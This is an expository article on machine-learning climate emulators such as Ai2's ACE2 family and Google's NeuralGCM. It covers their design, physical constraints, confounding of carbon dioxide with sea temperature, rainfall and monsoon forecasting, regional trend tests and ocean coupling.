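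The corrections reduced errors in average rainfall over land by 9 to 25% and errors in land temperature by a similar amount. But they also created new errors about as large as the old ones. The air over the tropical rain belts lost up to 10 millimetres of water vapour, the tropical circulation weakened, and heavy rain became too rare. When Kwa and colleagues corrected the wind as well, temperature errors grew within a week and the model eventually broke down. The corrections were trained offline, which has the weaknesses described earlier.

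These results probably explain much of the change of approach. A corrected model also has to solve all the coarse model's equations, so the only computing it saves comes from the coarse grid. Meanwhile, emulators had begun to beat physics-based weather forecasts, and NVIDIA had published a network design that stayed stable in long runs. *ACE* (Watt-Meyer, Dresdner and colleagues, 2023) used that design to emulate a whole atmosphere model.

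Ai2's researchers trained ACE on 100 years of output from a conventional model with 100-kilometre cells, the same sea surface temperatures every year and fixed greenhouse gases. They preferred model output to the ERA5 reanalysis because a model can produce as much data as they want, including data for climates that have not happened. A model's heat and water budgets are also easier to interpret, because each correction toward observations in a reanalysis adds or removes heat and water without a physical cause.

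ACE reproduced the average climate of its reference model well. For 41 of 44 variables, it came closer than the reference model itself did when run on a coarser 200-kilometre grid, the usual way to save computing. It also simulated 100 years without breaking down, although the average surface pressure drifted and rainfall varied too much from year to year. E3SM, a US Department of Energy project, describes a version of ACE that imitates its own atmosphere model, so the method is not specific to one model. But when the Ai2 team gave ACE the observed sea temperatures of 1990 to 2020, the air near the ground was 0.27 °C too cold on average, and the simulation missed the year-to-year changes.

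### How ACE2 works

In *ACE2*, Watt-Meyer, Henn and colleagues (2024) trained the next version on decades of changing sea temperatures and added carbon dioxide as an input. They trained one copy on ERA5 and another on SHiELD, a coarser relative of X-SHiELD with cells of about 100 kilometres. Later versions differ mainly in their training data.

| Version | Year | Training data |
|---|---|---|
| ACE | 2023 | A physical model with the same ocean temperatures every year |
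| ACE2-ERA5 | 2024 | ERA5, from 1940 onward |
| ACE2-SHiELD | 2024 | SHiELD with historical ocean temperatures and carbon dioxide |
| ACE2-SOM | 2024 | SHiELD with a simplified ocean and one, two or four times the carbon dioxide of 1997 |
| ACE2S-SHiELD+ | 2026 | A mixture of SHiELD runs, including some in which ocean temperature and carbon dioxide vary independently |

ACE2 has a grid of about 1°, or roughly 65,000 points, with eight layers of air above each. In every layer it stores the temperature, the total amount of water and two components of the wind. Six more variables at or near the surface bring the total to 38 numbers per point. The network receives these along with the sunlight, the sea surface temperature, the sea ice, the shape of the land and a single global value for carbon dioxide. It predicts the 38 numbers six hours later, plus 12 other quantities, such as rainfall and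 the heat flowing between the surface and the air. Ai2 repeats this step about 73,000 times to simulate 50 years.

The network is a spherical Fourier neural operator. A Fourier transform breaks a sound into pure tones, and the equivalent on a sphere breaks a map into patterns known as spherical harmonics. Any map of temperature T is a sum

T = Σ a(ℓ, m) · Y(ℓ, m)

in which each Y is a fixed pattern of highs and lows covering the globe, each a is the strength of that pattern, and a larger ℓ means finer detail. The network calculates the strengths, multiplies them by learned weights and adds the patterns back together into a map. A smaller network then processes each grid point separately. Several such blocks follow one another.

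Since every pattern covers the globe, a single step can connect any two places. An emulator with a six-hour step needs some of this reach, because the fastest waves in the atmosphere travel more than 6,000 kilometres in that time. But the same reach makes it easy for ACE2 to learn statistical shortcuts between distant places, which NeuralGCM's column-by-column design is meant to prevent.

To stop the drift in pressure, Watt-Meyer and colleagues built physical constraints into ACE2. After each step, the model adds the same small amount to the surface pressure everywhere so that the total mass of dry air stays constant. It also rescales the rain:

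P′ = P × ⟨E − ΔW/Δt⟩ / ⟨P⟩

where P is the rain the network predicted, E is evaporation, ΔW/Δt is the rate at which water in the air increases, and ⟨ ⟩ means a global average. Suppose evaporation averages 3.0 millimetres a day and the air gains 0.1 millimetres of water a day. Rain must then average 2.9 millimetres. If the network predicted 3.1, the model reduces rain everywhere by about 6%. A last adjustment balances the water in each column. The model applies all these corrections during training too, so the network learns with them in place.

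ACE2 has no such constraint on energy, but the version trained on ERA5 simulated 1,000 years with repeating ocean temperatures and showed no drift. Its error in water vapour for 2020 was 1.05 millimetres, close to NeuralGCM's 1.09. It also reproduced the Madden–Julian oscillation, a band of tropical rain that moves slowly east from the Indian Ocean, which SHiELD fails to simulate properly. Its short forecasts were less accurate than those of GraphCast and ECMWF's physical model.

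### Choosing a version by its climate

ACE2's training minimizes errors over two steps, or 12 hours, but a low error over that period doesn't reliably indicate that the model's long-term climate will be accurate. Suppose an emulator's temperature errors after six hours are typically 0.5 °C and mostly random. If the emulator is also 0.01 °C too warm on average, its mean squared error rises from 0.25 to 0.2501, or 0.04%. An increase that small has little effect on training, but the bias recurs at each of the four steps in a day and can gradually shift the simulation toward a different climate.

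The Ai2 team saw the effect in the first ACE when it trained five networks that differed only in their random starting weights. The networks made nearly equal errors on short forecasts, but some of their climate biases differed by up to a factor of four. More training doesn't necessarily help. With ACE2-SOM, the simulated climate was usually best before the 15th pass through the data, while short-range errors on the training data were sometimes still falling after the 30th.

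Ai2 therefore chooses among saved copies of the network, called checkpoints, by running them. After each pass through the data, the ACE2 team made eight simulations of five years and calculated

α = (1/C) Σ_c √[ Σ_i w_i · (ē_ci)² ]

where ē_ci is the error in variable c at grid point i, averaged over time and over all eight runs, w_i is that point's share of the Earth's surface, and C is the number of variables. As in NeuralGCM's bias loss, averaging before squaring leaves mainly the persistent errors. The team trained four networks, took the best checkpoint from each and compared these in twelve further runs that started in different decades.

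This test measures a model's skill only in the climates it includes, and they usually leave out the one that matters most for a projection. In an experiment with ACE2-SOM, Ai2 trained several networks on a simulation of steadily rising carbon dioxide. The network that scored best in conditions similar to its training data was among the worst at simulating the stable climates reached when carbon dioxide is held at fixed concentrations.

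### Two causes that rise together

In an AMIP run, extra carbon dioxide should have little effect on the air near the ground, because most of its warming comes through the ocean, whose temperature is prescribed. But it directly cools the stratosphere, the layer above about 10 to 15 kilometres, within weeks by radiating heat to space. A network has to learn both effects, but they are hard to separate in the historical record because carbon dioxide and sea temperature have risen together.

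A simple equation shows the difficulty. Let s be the rise in sea surface temperature, c the rise in carbon dioxide and T the rise in air temperature near the ground, and suppose that a network learns

T = a·s + b·c

If carbon dioxide rose in exact proportion to sea temperature, so that c = k·s, this becomes T = (a + b·k)·s, and the data determine only the sum a + b·k. Suppose the sea and the air both warmed by 0.6 °C while carbon dioxide rose by 100 parts per million. The network can fit the data perfectly by attributing all of the air's warming to the sea or all of it to carbon dioxide. But if the sea then warms by 4 °C while carbon dioxide stays the same, the first version predicts 4 °C of air warming and the second none.

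The real record is a little more helpful, because an El Niño warms the sea for about a year without a matching jump in carbon dioxide, but it is still little help with the slow trends. Beucler, Neelin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial Intelligence Pathways from Weather to Climate* that history contains only one example of the slow response to forcings, and that the forcings changed together.

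ACE2 did not correctly separate the effects of carbon dioxide and sea surface temperature. Watt-Meyer and colleagues ran the SHiELD version with historical sea temperatures but kept carbon dioxide at its 1940 level. The stratosphere stopped cooling, as it should have, but much of the warming near the ground also disappeared, mainly over land at high latitudes. In *Disentangling the effects of sea surface temperature and CO2*, Clark, Arcomano and colleagues (2026) later held carbon dioxide at its 1979 level and ran SHiELD itself the same way to see what the emulator should produce. ACE2-SHiELD warmed by only about 0.3 °C between 1980 and 2020, far too little. In another test, with the sea 4 °C warmer and carbon dioxide unchanged, the emulator made the air over land colder.

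Leaving carbon dioxide out is a poor solution, because the model then cannot respond to the gas at all. A version of ACE2 without it somewhat underestimated both the warming near the ground and the cooling of the stratosphere. Leaving it out can still make sense when the only training data are historical. Because carbon dioxide rises steadily, a network can infer the date from it and memorize when particular events happened, such as major El Niños. For this reason, Henn, Bretherton and colleagues (2026), in *AIMIP Phase 1*, barred it as an input to the AI models they compared, including Ai2's own ACE2.1.

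If Ai2 added carbon dioxide to the inputs of NeuralGCM's network and retrained it on ERA5, the same ambiguity would arise.

### A simplified ocean and three times the carbon dioxide

Clark, Watt-Meyer and colleagues (2024), in *ACE2-SOM*, gave the emulator a much wider range of climates. They also connected it to a slab ocean, which treats the upper ocean as a layer of well-mixed water without moving currents. Its temperature T follows

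ρ·C·h · dT/dt = F + Q

where ρ is the density of water, C its heat capacity, h the depth of the layer, F the heat arriving from the air and sunlight, and Q a fixed estimate of the heat that currents bring in. If the layer is 50 metres deep, an extra four watts per square metre initially warms it by about 0.6 °C a year. The sea can therefore respond to carbon dioxide, and it settles into a new climate within about a decade, much sooner than a full ocean would.

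Clark and colleagues trained the emulator on 40 years of data from each of three SHiELD simulations, which had already adjusted to one, two or four times the carbon dioxide level of 1997. They then tested it at three times that level. It stayed stable and reproduced SHiELD's climate closely. Its errors in average surface temperature and rainfall were 74% and 70% smaller than those of SHiELD run on a 400-kilometre grid.

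Those figures overstate how well the emulator predicted climate change. The coarse model had much the same errors in every climate, so they mostly cancelled when Clark and colleagues measured the change from one climate to another. On that measure, ACE2-SOM's error in the pattern of warming was only about 25% smaller than the coarse model's. Its heaviest daily rain increased by about 6% for each degree of warming, as in SHiELD, although at full resolution it produced too few of the most extreme cases. The test climate also lay between two climates in the training data, so the test provides little evidence of how the emulator would perform outside that range.

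The next test raised carbon dioxide by 2% a year for 70 years. Surface temperature and rainfall followed SHiELD well, but conditions in the stratosphere jumped in two different years. Clark and colleagues suspect that the network learned to associate certain ranges of carbon dioxide with certain amounts of water in the stratosphere, instead of learning how that water changes over six hours.

The same behavior was much clearer after an abrupt quadrupling of carbon dioxide. In SHiELD, the lower atmosphere warmed gradually as the ocean warmed. In ACE2-SOM, it reached the temperature of a fully adjusted climate within about 90 days, when the ocean had barely started to warm, and the stratosphere took less than 15 days. The emulator seemed to shift the atmosphere directly to the climate associated with the new carbon dioxide level.

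That violated conservation of energy. The air gained almost 10 millimetres of water vapour in those 90 days. Evaporating that much water takes about 25 million joules per square metre, or roughly three watts per square metre throughout the period, and nothing in the simulation supplied that heat. The water constraint made the rainfall less accurate. Evaporation had not increased enough to supply the extra vapour, so the constraint balanced the water budget by cutting global rainfall by almost a millimetre a day, about ten times the drop in SHiELD.

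The slab ocean warmed at a realistic rate, but only because several errors cancelled. For example, the sea emitted 5 to 10 watts per square metre too much infrared radiation, which would have required water about 1 to 2 °C warmer. To find the cause, Clark and colleagues kept the atmosphere fixed and changed only the carbon dioxide value. The infrared radiation leaving the sea should depend on the water's temperature, not the gas above it, but in ACE2-SOM it changed anyway.

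### Varying the two causes separately

In 2026 Clark and colleagues dealt with the problem by making training data in which the two causes no longer moved together. They ran SHiELD nine times for five years. In every run the whole sea surface warmed steadily by 1 °C a year, while carbon dioxide jumped to a new random level every 30 days:

X = 2ⁿ × X₀

Here n is a random number between −2 and 2, and X₀ is one, two or four times the 1997 level. The concentration therefore ranged from about 90 to 5,800 parts per million. Clark and colleagues used powers of two because each doubling of carbon dioxide has roughly the same effect on radiation. They chose 30 days mainly to give the stratosphere time to adjust, and most of that adjustment happens within a couple of weeks.

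No real planet would behave like this, but the runs give a network examples of a warm sea under air with little carbon dioxide and a cool sea under air with a lot. Clark and colleagues trained ACE2S-SHiELD+ on 30 years each of these simulations, historical simulations and simulations of the stable climates. The 90-year total was less than either earlier model had needed. The "S" in "ACE2S" stands for stochastic, because the network uses random input to produce different possible outcomes. Its training score is related to the one used for NeuralGCM's ensembles.

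The new emulator simulated warming accurately when carbon dioxide stayed at its 1979 level. With the sea 4 °C warmer, its typical error in the pattern of air temperature change was 0.22 °C, and land warmed as it should. After carbon dioxide abruptly quadrupled, its lower atmosphere warmed at the same rate as SHiELD's, and its stratosphere cooled by about 7 °C over two months.

ACE2S-SHiELD+ also captured a rapid change in clouds, which ACE does not simulate explicitly. Within a week of the quadrupling, less sunlight was reflected over the oceans in SHiELD, mostly because there was less cloud. The effect was largest off the west coasts of Africa, the Americas and Australia, and ACE2S-SHiELD+ produced nearly the same pattern.

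Clark and colleagues also tested whether a physical constraint could replace the new simulations. They trained versions with and without the simulations, and with and without a rule that conserves global energy by adding the same temperature correction everywhere. The rule had to allow for the 1.13 watts of unexplained heat per square metre that SHiELD itself gains. Without the new simulations, the rule slowed the emulator's response to a quadrupling of carbon dioxide but did not correct it. With them, the emulator roughly conserved energy even without the rule. A correct global energy total evidently does not ensure that a network puts heat in the right place or calculates its flows correctly.

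These results are strong evidence for the method, but the tests differed less from the emulator's training data than they seem to. That data included seas up to 5 °C warmer than normal and far more extreme levels of carbon dioxide, so the tests were mostly new combinations of familiar conditions. Each version also had only two networks, and the result for the full adjustment to a quadrupling of carbon dioxide comes from a single ten-year run.

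Clark and colleagues found another problem in very long runs. They simulated 1,000 years in each of four climates, and three of the runs stayed stable. In the fourth, the stratosphere lost nearly all its water in year 506, and the air near the ground then warmed by 1.6 °C over about eight years. The researchers have not found the cause. A fault this rare probably wouldn't appear in a single 50-year run, but it might appear in a large ensemble.

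### Errors from the reference model

All of these tests measure how well ACE copies SHiELD. As Beucler and colleagues note, this shows that an emulator matches its reference model, not that it matches the Earth. If SHiELD's clouds respond wrongly to warming, a perfect emulator's will too, and comparing the two will show no error. The CMIP6 models differ so widely in how much warming they simulate that at least some of them must be substantially wrong, and an emulator would copy those as readily as the good ones.

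Ai2 can reduce this problem by copying a better model. *HiRO-ACE* (2025) describes a pair of networks trained on X-SHiELD. One simulates the global atmosphere at 100 kilometres, and the other adds detail down to 3 kilometres in places the user selects, a process called downscaling. *Extreme events and statistics in an AI emulator* (2026) covers HiRO-ACE's successor, whose distributions of rain, wind and pressure matched X-SHiELD's out to roughly the most extreme value in a million. X-SHiELD needs fewer uncertain formulas for storms than a coarse model, but it can still be wrong, and it takes too much computing to run for long in many different climates.

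ACE2S-SHiELD+ also leaves out much of what a projection needs. Carbon dioxide is the only greenhouse gas it can vary, and it has no input for aerosols, which differ from place to place and have their own effects on clouds. Its ocean has no changing currents, and its sea ice follows the same cycle every year, so it misses a process that strengthens warming near the poles. A separate Ai2 model, SamudrACE, connects ACE2 to an emulator of the full ocean, but it is not yet clear whether the combined model would need equally varied training data for the ocean.

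An emulator trained on ERA5 avoids SHiELD's biases, but its training data cover only about the past 80 years. Ai2 says that such models struggle to make reliable projections of climates nobody has experienced. The remedy that worked for ACE2S-SHiELD+, changing carbon dioxide at random every 30 days, can't be applied to the real atmosphere.

Clark and colleagues consider it an open question whether a model based entirely on machine learning can simulate the past more accurately than physical models and still respond plausibly to new forcings. They think hybrids such as NeuralGCM may have an advantage, although NeuralGCM still uses its neural network to represent radiation, and therefore the effect of carbon dioxide.

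## Rainfall, seasonal forecasts and regional trends

Ai2 wants NeuralGCM+ to help estimate how rainfall and water supply could change by mid-century in places such as the southwestern United States. That takes more than an accurate estimate of global warming, and regional rainfall is one of the things climate models simulate worst. The original NeuralGCM did not predict rain. Ai2 also aims for the coupled model to reproduce the regional temperature and rainfall of the past 50 years with smaller errors than conventional models.

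### Why regional rain is harder than global temperature

Earth's average temperature depends mainly on how much energy the planet absorbs and emits. Winds move heat between regions, which barely changes the average, but a region's rain depends heavily on those winds. If the Pacific storms that bring Arizona its winter rain passed 300 kilometres further north, global rainfall would hardly change, but Arizona would lose much of its water.

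Several influences can also push a region's rain in opposite directions, so a small error in one of them can turn a projected increase into a decrease. *Will monsoons become impossible to predict?*, an opinion article in Hindustan Times, reports that India's monsoon rain declined by 5 to 10% between 1950 and 2000, and that most climate models fail to reproduce the decline, partly because greenhouse gases and aerosols had competing effects. Yuval and colleagues point out that in some regions, the errors in a model's simulation of present-day rain are as large as the changes it projects.

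Chance variation makes regional rainfall trends even harder to check. Suppose a dry region's yearly rainfall typically varies by 25% around its average. A 20-year average is then uncertain by about 25/√20 = 5.6%, and the difference between two such averages by about 8%, so a real decline of 5% would be hard to distinguish from chance. Averaging 40 model runs reduces the uncertainty in that difference to about 1.3%, but there is only one observed record to check the result against.

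An error in rainfall also becomes a larger percentage error in the water supply. Over many years, the water left for rivers and aquifers is roughly precipitation minus evaporation. If 400 millimetres of rain fall on a dry river basin in a year and 360 evaporate, 40 are left. If evaporation stayed the same, a 5% drop in rain would halve what is left. In practice, less water would evaporate from drier soil, but a warmer climate tends to increase evaporation.

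*Benchmarking Regional Thermodynamic Trends in an AI Emulator, ACE2* (Rucker, Baxter and colleagues, 2025) reports that the air about three kilometres up over the Southwest became drier between 1981 and 2014 in the ERA5 reanalysis, but not in conventional models. Air can hold about 7% more water vapour for each degree of warming, so humidity normally rises with temperature if there is enough water to evaporate. A model that gets the humidity trend wrong will probably also misjudge how quickly soil and reservoirs lose water.

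NeuralGCM's coarse grid is another obstacle. The rainfall version has cells about 280 kilometres wide, so fewer than four cover Arizona. Most of the Colorado River's water comes from mountain snow, and cells this large average the peaks and valleys together.

### The water budget of a column

The first NeuralGCM learned how much water to add to each layer of a column of air or remove from it, but not how much fell as rain. A column that loses a little water might have had heavy rain and strong evaporation, or light rain and almost no evaporation. Users could therefore calculate only the difference between evaporation E and precipitation P:

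E − P = (1/g) ∫₀¹ (dq/dt) · p_s dσ

Here q is the amount of water in each kilogram of air, counting vapour, cloud droplets and ice. The rate dq/dt is the neural network's contribution, without the water that winds carry in from neighbouring columns. The surface pressure is p_s, gravity is g, and σ is height expressed as a fraction of surface pressure, so the integral adds up all the layers. (The published formula has P − E on the left, which would need a minus sign on the right.)

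For example, a layer 100 hectopascals thick contains about 1,020 kilograms of air above each square metre. If the network removes one gram of water from every kilogram of air, the column loses about one kilogram of water, which would cover the square metre to a depth of one millimetre. Precipitation must then exceed evaporation by one millimetre, so if 1.2 millimetres of rain fell, 0.2 millimetres evaporated.

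Yuval and colleagues described a way to separate rain from evaporation in a preprint in December 2024 and published the final version in January 2026. They added a second, much smaller network that predicts rain from the state of the atmospheric column, then calculated evaporation from the water budget. An alternative version predicts evaporation from surface conditions and calculates rain from the budget.

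The evaporation version can produce negative rain, which is impossible. If the main network adds 0.10 millimetres of water to a column in an hour but the estimated evaporation is only 0.05, the calculated rain is −0.05 millimetres. The rain version cannot predict negative rain, but any error in its rain causes an error in its evaporation. Yuval and colleagues consider the evaporation version better in many respects, although they chose the rain version for their main results.

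The team trained the model on rain from IMERG, a NASA satellite dataset, for 2001 to 2018, and took the other variables from ERA5. ERA5's humidity and evaporation are consistent with its own rain, which often differs greatly from IMERG's, so a model that balances its water budget cannot match IMERG's rain and ERA5's humidity and evaporation at once. The team prioritized rain and cut the scaling factor for humidity by a factor of 100. Humidity then made up only about 3% of the training loss, compared with 10% for rain and 20% for evaporation. IMERG also tends to underestimate light rain and overestimate heavy rain.

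### How realistic the rain is

In simulations with historical sea surface temperatures, the new NeuralGCM model's average rainfall for 2002 to 2014 differed from IMERG's by 0.45 millimetres a day, compared with 0.74 for 37 conventional models with a prescribed ocean. The improvement was larger over land, where NeuralGCM's error was 0.30 and the conventional models' was 0.76. NeuralGCM did about as well as ERA5, which is corrected with observations every 12 hours, but placed the tropical rain belt over the Atlantic too far north.

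The comparison favours NeuralGCM somewhat, because it was trained on IMERG and most of the test years were in its training data. But the improvement in average rain looks real, because NeuralGCM was also more accurate than the conventional models when measured against GPCP, a rainfall dataset not used in its training, and its errors stayed similar in 2019 to 2022, after the training period.

The size of the benefit in a dry region is less clear. An error of 0.30 millimetres a day adds up to 110 millimetres a year, and Phoenix gets only about 180. Errors are usually smaller in dry places, but a global average doesn't show by how much. The rain network also has eight adjustable numbers of its own for each grid point, and these could store part of the local rainfall pattern.

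Yuval explains that conventional models tend to produce drizzle too often and heavy rain too rarely. For the wettest day of the year, NeuralGCM's errors over land were 38 to 55% smaller than those of three CMIP6 models. NeuralGCM's errors were only 25% larger than the difference between two rainfall datasets, GPCP and IMERG, which is a rough measure of uncertainty in the observations. NeuralGCM still produced too little of the most extreme rain.

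Summer rain over land usually peaks in the late afternoon or evening, but many models put the peak around noon. NeuralGCM also reproduces this timing much better. However, its rain rises and falls unrealistically from hour to hour, probably because training compared only six-hour totals. The evaporation version does not have this fault.

In forecasts for 2020, NeuralGCM predicted rain better than ECMWF's ensemble for all 15 days when the team compared both on the coarse grid. After about a week, though, it predicted unusually heavy rain less well than a forecast based only on how often such rain had fallen in the past. Yuval says the grid is too coarse for operational forecasts.

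An independent test raises doubts about the model's stability in long simulations. In *A PMP-inspired Evaluation Framework for Assessing Deep-Learning Earth System Models*, Pallotta, Duan and colleagues (2026) ran both versions with the standard AMIP sea surface temperatures instead of ERA5's. Three runs of the evaporation version stayed stable until the end of 2014, but no run of the rain version did. The runs apparently started in 1979, which would make them about 35 years long, compared with 22 years in Google's tests. If so, Google's failure rate, which implies a 99.7% chance of lasting 50 years, is probably far too optimistic. However, Chen, Leung and colleagues completed three 36-year runs of the rain version, and it is unclear why the results differ.

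### Forecasting the cyclone season

Google's own work has focused on forecasts weeks to months ahead. *Advancing Seasonal Prediction of Tropical Cyclone Activity* (Zhang, Rao and colleagues, 2025) tested whether NeuralGCM could predict how many tropical cyclones would form in a season. The study was a collaboration between the University of Illinois, Google and the Geophysical Fluid Dynamics Laboratory. It used the original 1.4° model, which does not predict rain.

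For every year from 1990 to 2023, the team started 20 slightly different runs on 1 July and continued them for about five months. A real forecaster would not know the sea temperatures for those months, so the team estimated them:

SST(t) = C(t) + [SST(t₀) − C(t₀)]

where C is the average temperature for the time of year and t₀ is 1 July. If the tropical Atlantic is 0.6 °C warmer than usual on 1 July, the model keeps it 0.6 °C warmer than usual through November. The team treated sea ice the same way. This is a reasonable guess because tropical oceans change temperature slowly.

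The predicted and observed numbers of cyclones had a correlation of about 0.7 in both the North Atlantic and the northeastern Pacific, so the forecasts accounted for about half of the year-to-year variation (0.7² = 0.49). Zhang and colleagues compared these results with those of two conventional models, HiRAM and FLOR, using the same years and ensemble sizes.

| Correlation with observed cyclone numbers | HiRAM, 1990–2010 | NeuralGCM, 1990–2010 | FLOR, 1981–2014 | NeuralGCM, 1981–2014 |
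|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Atlantic | 0.88 | 0.74–0.87 | 0.60–0.75 | 0.67–0.76 |
| Northeastern Pacific | 0.61 | 0.54–0.73 | 0.47–0.60 | 0.53–0.65 |
| Northwestern Pacific | 0.34 | 0.19–0.47 | 0.27–0.44 | 0.09–0.23 |

NeuralGCM was competitive in the first two regions despite its coarser grid, but it was worse than FLOR in the northwestern Pacific and had little skill in the northern Indian Ocean. It also had difficulty producing the strongest storms, and its cyclone season ended too early, with 17% of activity in October and November instead of 25%. Its monthly predictions of the wider atmosphere were generally less accurate than those of ECMWF's seasonal model, which also simulates the ocean.

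Most of the test years fall within NeuralGCM's training period, but its training used forecasts of no more than five days, so it could not learn directly how a whole season develops. The results are good evidence that its atmosphere responds realistically to unusual ocean temperatures, at least in parts of the tropics. NeuralGCM+ will need that ability too, but it will have to calculate the ocean temperatures itself, because a warm patch observed in July 2026 can't be used to predict ocean temperatures in 2050.

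### The Indian monsoon

NeuralGCM's best-known practical use is forecasting the start of India's monsoon, which many farmers wait for before planting. If they mistake an early shower for the monsoon and plant, their seedlings can die in the dry weather that follows. In 2025, India's agriculture ministry sent 38 million farmers in 13 states weekly forecasts of the local start date, based partly on NeuralGCM (Graham and Hoyer, 2025, *How AI is helping 38 million farmers with advance weather predictions*).

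In *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access*, Masiwal, Aitken and colleagues (2026) describe how the organizers chose the models. They tested six AI models and ECMWF's physical model against rain gauges. For forecasts up to 15 days ahead, most models predicted the start date in central India about two days more accurately than the historical average. NeuralGCM's probability forecasts had some skill out to about 20 days.

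*Artificial intelligence is helping Indian farmers adapt to climate change*, from the University of Chicago Institute for Climate and Sustainable Growth, says that NeuralGCM and AIFS, ECMWF's AI model, predicted the monsoon best. Masiwal and colleagues more cautiously report that they had too few seasons to rank the models definitively and that no model was best on every measure. They chose NeuralGCM and AIFS partly for practical reasons, such as being quick to run over many past years.

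The 2025 season was a good test because the monsoon behaved unusually. It reached southern India on 24 May, eight days early, and then stalled for more than two weeks. Both models predicted the early rain and the long dry period in forecasts that started on 20 May.

A forecast is useful to farmers only if it improves on what they already know. In *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making*, Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues (2026) built a simple statistical model of that knowledge. In one area, past records gave a 9% chance that the monsoon would start in the week after 26 June. If it had not started by 26 June, the chance rose to 42%, because only about a fifth of past start dates fell after that. NeuralGCM's unadjusted forecasts were overconfident and did worse than this model. Even after a statistical correction, they did worse on some measures at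 longer range.

The farmers therefore received a blend of NeuralGCM, AIFS and the statistical model. For forecasts one week ahead, the blend's error score was about 15% better than the statistical model's, and it kept a smaller advantage up to four weeks ahead. In May 2026, India's weather service launched its own AI-assisted forecasts of the monsoon's start, covering 3,196 local districts, according to Business Standard's *IMD launches two AI-enabled monsoon forecast models for first time in India*.

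These tests are useful evidence about NeuralGCM's rainfall forecasts over a few weeks, but they have little bearing on mid-century projections. The model used average sea temperatures for the time of year, so its skill came largely from the initial state of the atmosphere.

### Regional trends since 1981

Rucker and colleagues tested whether models reproduce regional changes over several decades, which is closer to Ai2's aim. They ran NeuralGCM 37 times with historical sea temperatures and sea ice, starting the runs ten days apart in 1980 and ending them in 2023. They ran ACE2, Ai2's emulator, the same number of times until 2022. They compared both with ERA5 and with AMIP runs of dozens of conventional models over 1981 to 2014, the years all of them covered.

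A group of runs passed if ERA5's trend fell within the middle 90% of their trends. The table also includes one result, for temperature at different heights, where Rucker and colleagues mainly compared how close the models came.

| Trend, 1981–2014 | Conventional models | NeuralGCM | ACE2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid Arctic warming | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| Warming high above the tropics | Too strong | Passed | Passed |
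| Warming at different heights, northern midlatitudes | Least accurate | Too strong at many heights | Most accurate |
| Hottest day of the year, western Europe | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| Hottest day of the year, US Midwest | Too strong | Passed | Missed |
| Hottest day of the year, US Southwest | Passed | Too weak | Too weak |
| Drying of the air, US Southwest | Missed | Missed | Missed, but closest |
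| Drying of the air, southern South America | Missed | Missed | Passed |

The Southwest was NeuralGCM's worst region in this comparison, since the model missed both the increase in extreme heat and the drying. Rucker and colleagues write in their summary that the conventional models also missed the heat trend there, but report in their detailed results that those models reproduced it. The table follows the detailed results.

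A weakness of the test is that a group of runs with widely different trends passes more easily. Suppose ERA5 shows warming of 0.5 °C per decade. Runs that range from 0 to 0.6 °C would pass, while runs between 0.35 and 0.45 °C would fail, although all of them are close to the ERA5 trend. The conventional runs come from many different models, so their range is often wide, and they can pass even if a typical run is inaccurate.

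The failures in the Southwest are still significant because the test was easy in other ways. The models received the real ocean temperatures, and most of ERA5's record of the drying was in their training data. Training on forecasts of a few days was evidently not enough for them to reproduce the drying. Their results were similar inside and outside the training years, so whether they memorized the data doesn't explain much.

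Rucker and colleagues suspect that the two models missed the drying because they lack a land surface and so don't simulate soil moisture, which affects both humidity and heat. They did not test this explanation. Conventional models do simulate soil moisture and also missed the drying, so adding a land model might not solve the problem.

ACE2 often did better than NeuralGCM, which is also surprising because NeuralGCM has equations for the motion of the air. Rucker and colleagues suggest that ACE2 may benefit from having carbon dioxide as an input, or that NeuralGCM's network has to use some of its capacity to correct errors in the dynamical core. The carbon dioxide input may not give ACE2 the same advantage in the future, because ACE2 has trouble separating the effect of the gas from that of warmer seas.

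These results are from the original NeuralGCM, so they cover heat and humidity but not rain. Yuval and colleagues tested the rainfall version mainly on averages, extremes and timing, which a model can reproduce well while still getting regional trends wrong. Ai2's plan to compare regional temperature and rainfall over the past 50 years could help fill this gap if it includes trends as well as averages. Ai2 has said it will add an ocean, sea ice and more established physics, but not whether these additions include soil moisture.

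## Linking the atmosphere to the ocean and sea ice

There are no observations of sea surface temperatures for 2050, so NeuralGCM+ has to calculate the state of the ocean as it runs. Researchers could instead use temperatures from a conventional model's projection, but that projection would already determine most of what they want to find out, including how much the sea warms and where.

The ocean has absorbed about 90% of the heat that greenhouse gases have added to the planet. Heat that mixes down a kilometre has little effect on the air for decades, so a model that mixes too much heat downward will warm too slowly. Currents also affect where the surface warms. In the Atlantic, warm water flows north near the surface, cools, sinks and returns south at depth. If this circulation weakens, part of the North Atlantic can stay cool while the rest of the world warms, which shifts storms and rain.

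El Niño matters for Ai2's own example because El Niño winters tend to be wet in the southwestern United States, while winters with its cold counterpart, La Niña, tend to be dry. A model whose La Niñas are too weak or too evenly spaced would probably give inaccurate estimates of how long droughts there can last.

### One coupling cycle

A coupled model works in repeated cycles. Duncan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SamudrACE*, describe one for Ai2's emulator of the atmosphere, ocean and sea ice. It covers five days:

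1. The atmosphere model receives the sea surface temperature and the ice cover. It advances 20 steps of six hours while both stay fixed over the open sea.
2. At each step, it calculates the heat, fresh water and wind stress (the drag of the wind on the water) at the surface.
3. A program called a coupler averages these flows over the five days.
4. The ocean model uses the averages to advance five days in one step, and the coupler passes the new temperature and ice cover to the atmosphere.

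The heat entering the sea is

Q = S − R − L − H

where S is the sunlight the water absorbs, R the infrared radiation it loses overall, L the heat it loses through evaporation and H the heat it loses by contact with cooler air. Rough averages for the whole ocean are 170 watts per square metre for S, 55 for R, 100 for L and 14 for H, which leaves only 1. An error of 1% in the sunlight is therefore larger than the total.

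Salty water is denser than fresh water and sinks more easily, which helps drive the Atlantic circulation. Rain and rivers dilute the surface water, and evaporation makes it saltier. Wind stress drives the surface currents.

NeuralGCM has some of what this exchange requires. The table is based on the design described earlier, in which the neural network returns one total rate of change for each variable in each layer of air.

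| Quantity | What NeuralGCM has | What coupling would add |
|---|---|---|
| Sea surface temperature and ice cover | Reads both from a file | An ocean and ice model that calculates them |
| Rain and snow | Total precipitation, in the newer versions | A split between rain and snow |
| Evaporation | An estimate, in the newer versions | Conversion to heat loss |
| Wind stress | Wind in the lowest layer | A formula or network that turns wind into drag |
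| Heat exchanged by contact | Air temperature in the lowest layer | A similar formula or network |
| Sunlight and infrared radiation at the surface | No separate values | A radiation calculation |
| River water | No rivers or soil | A river model or average river flows |

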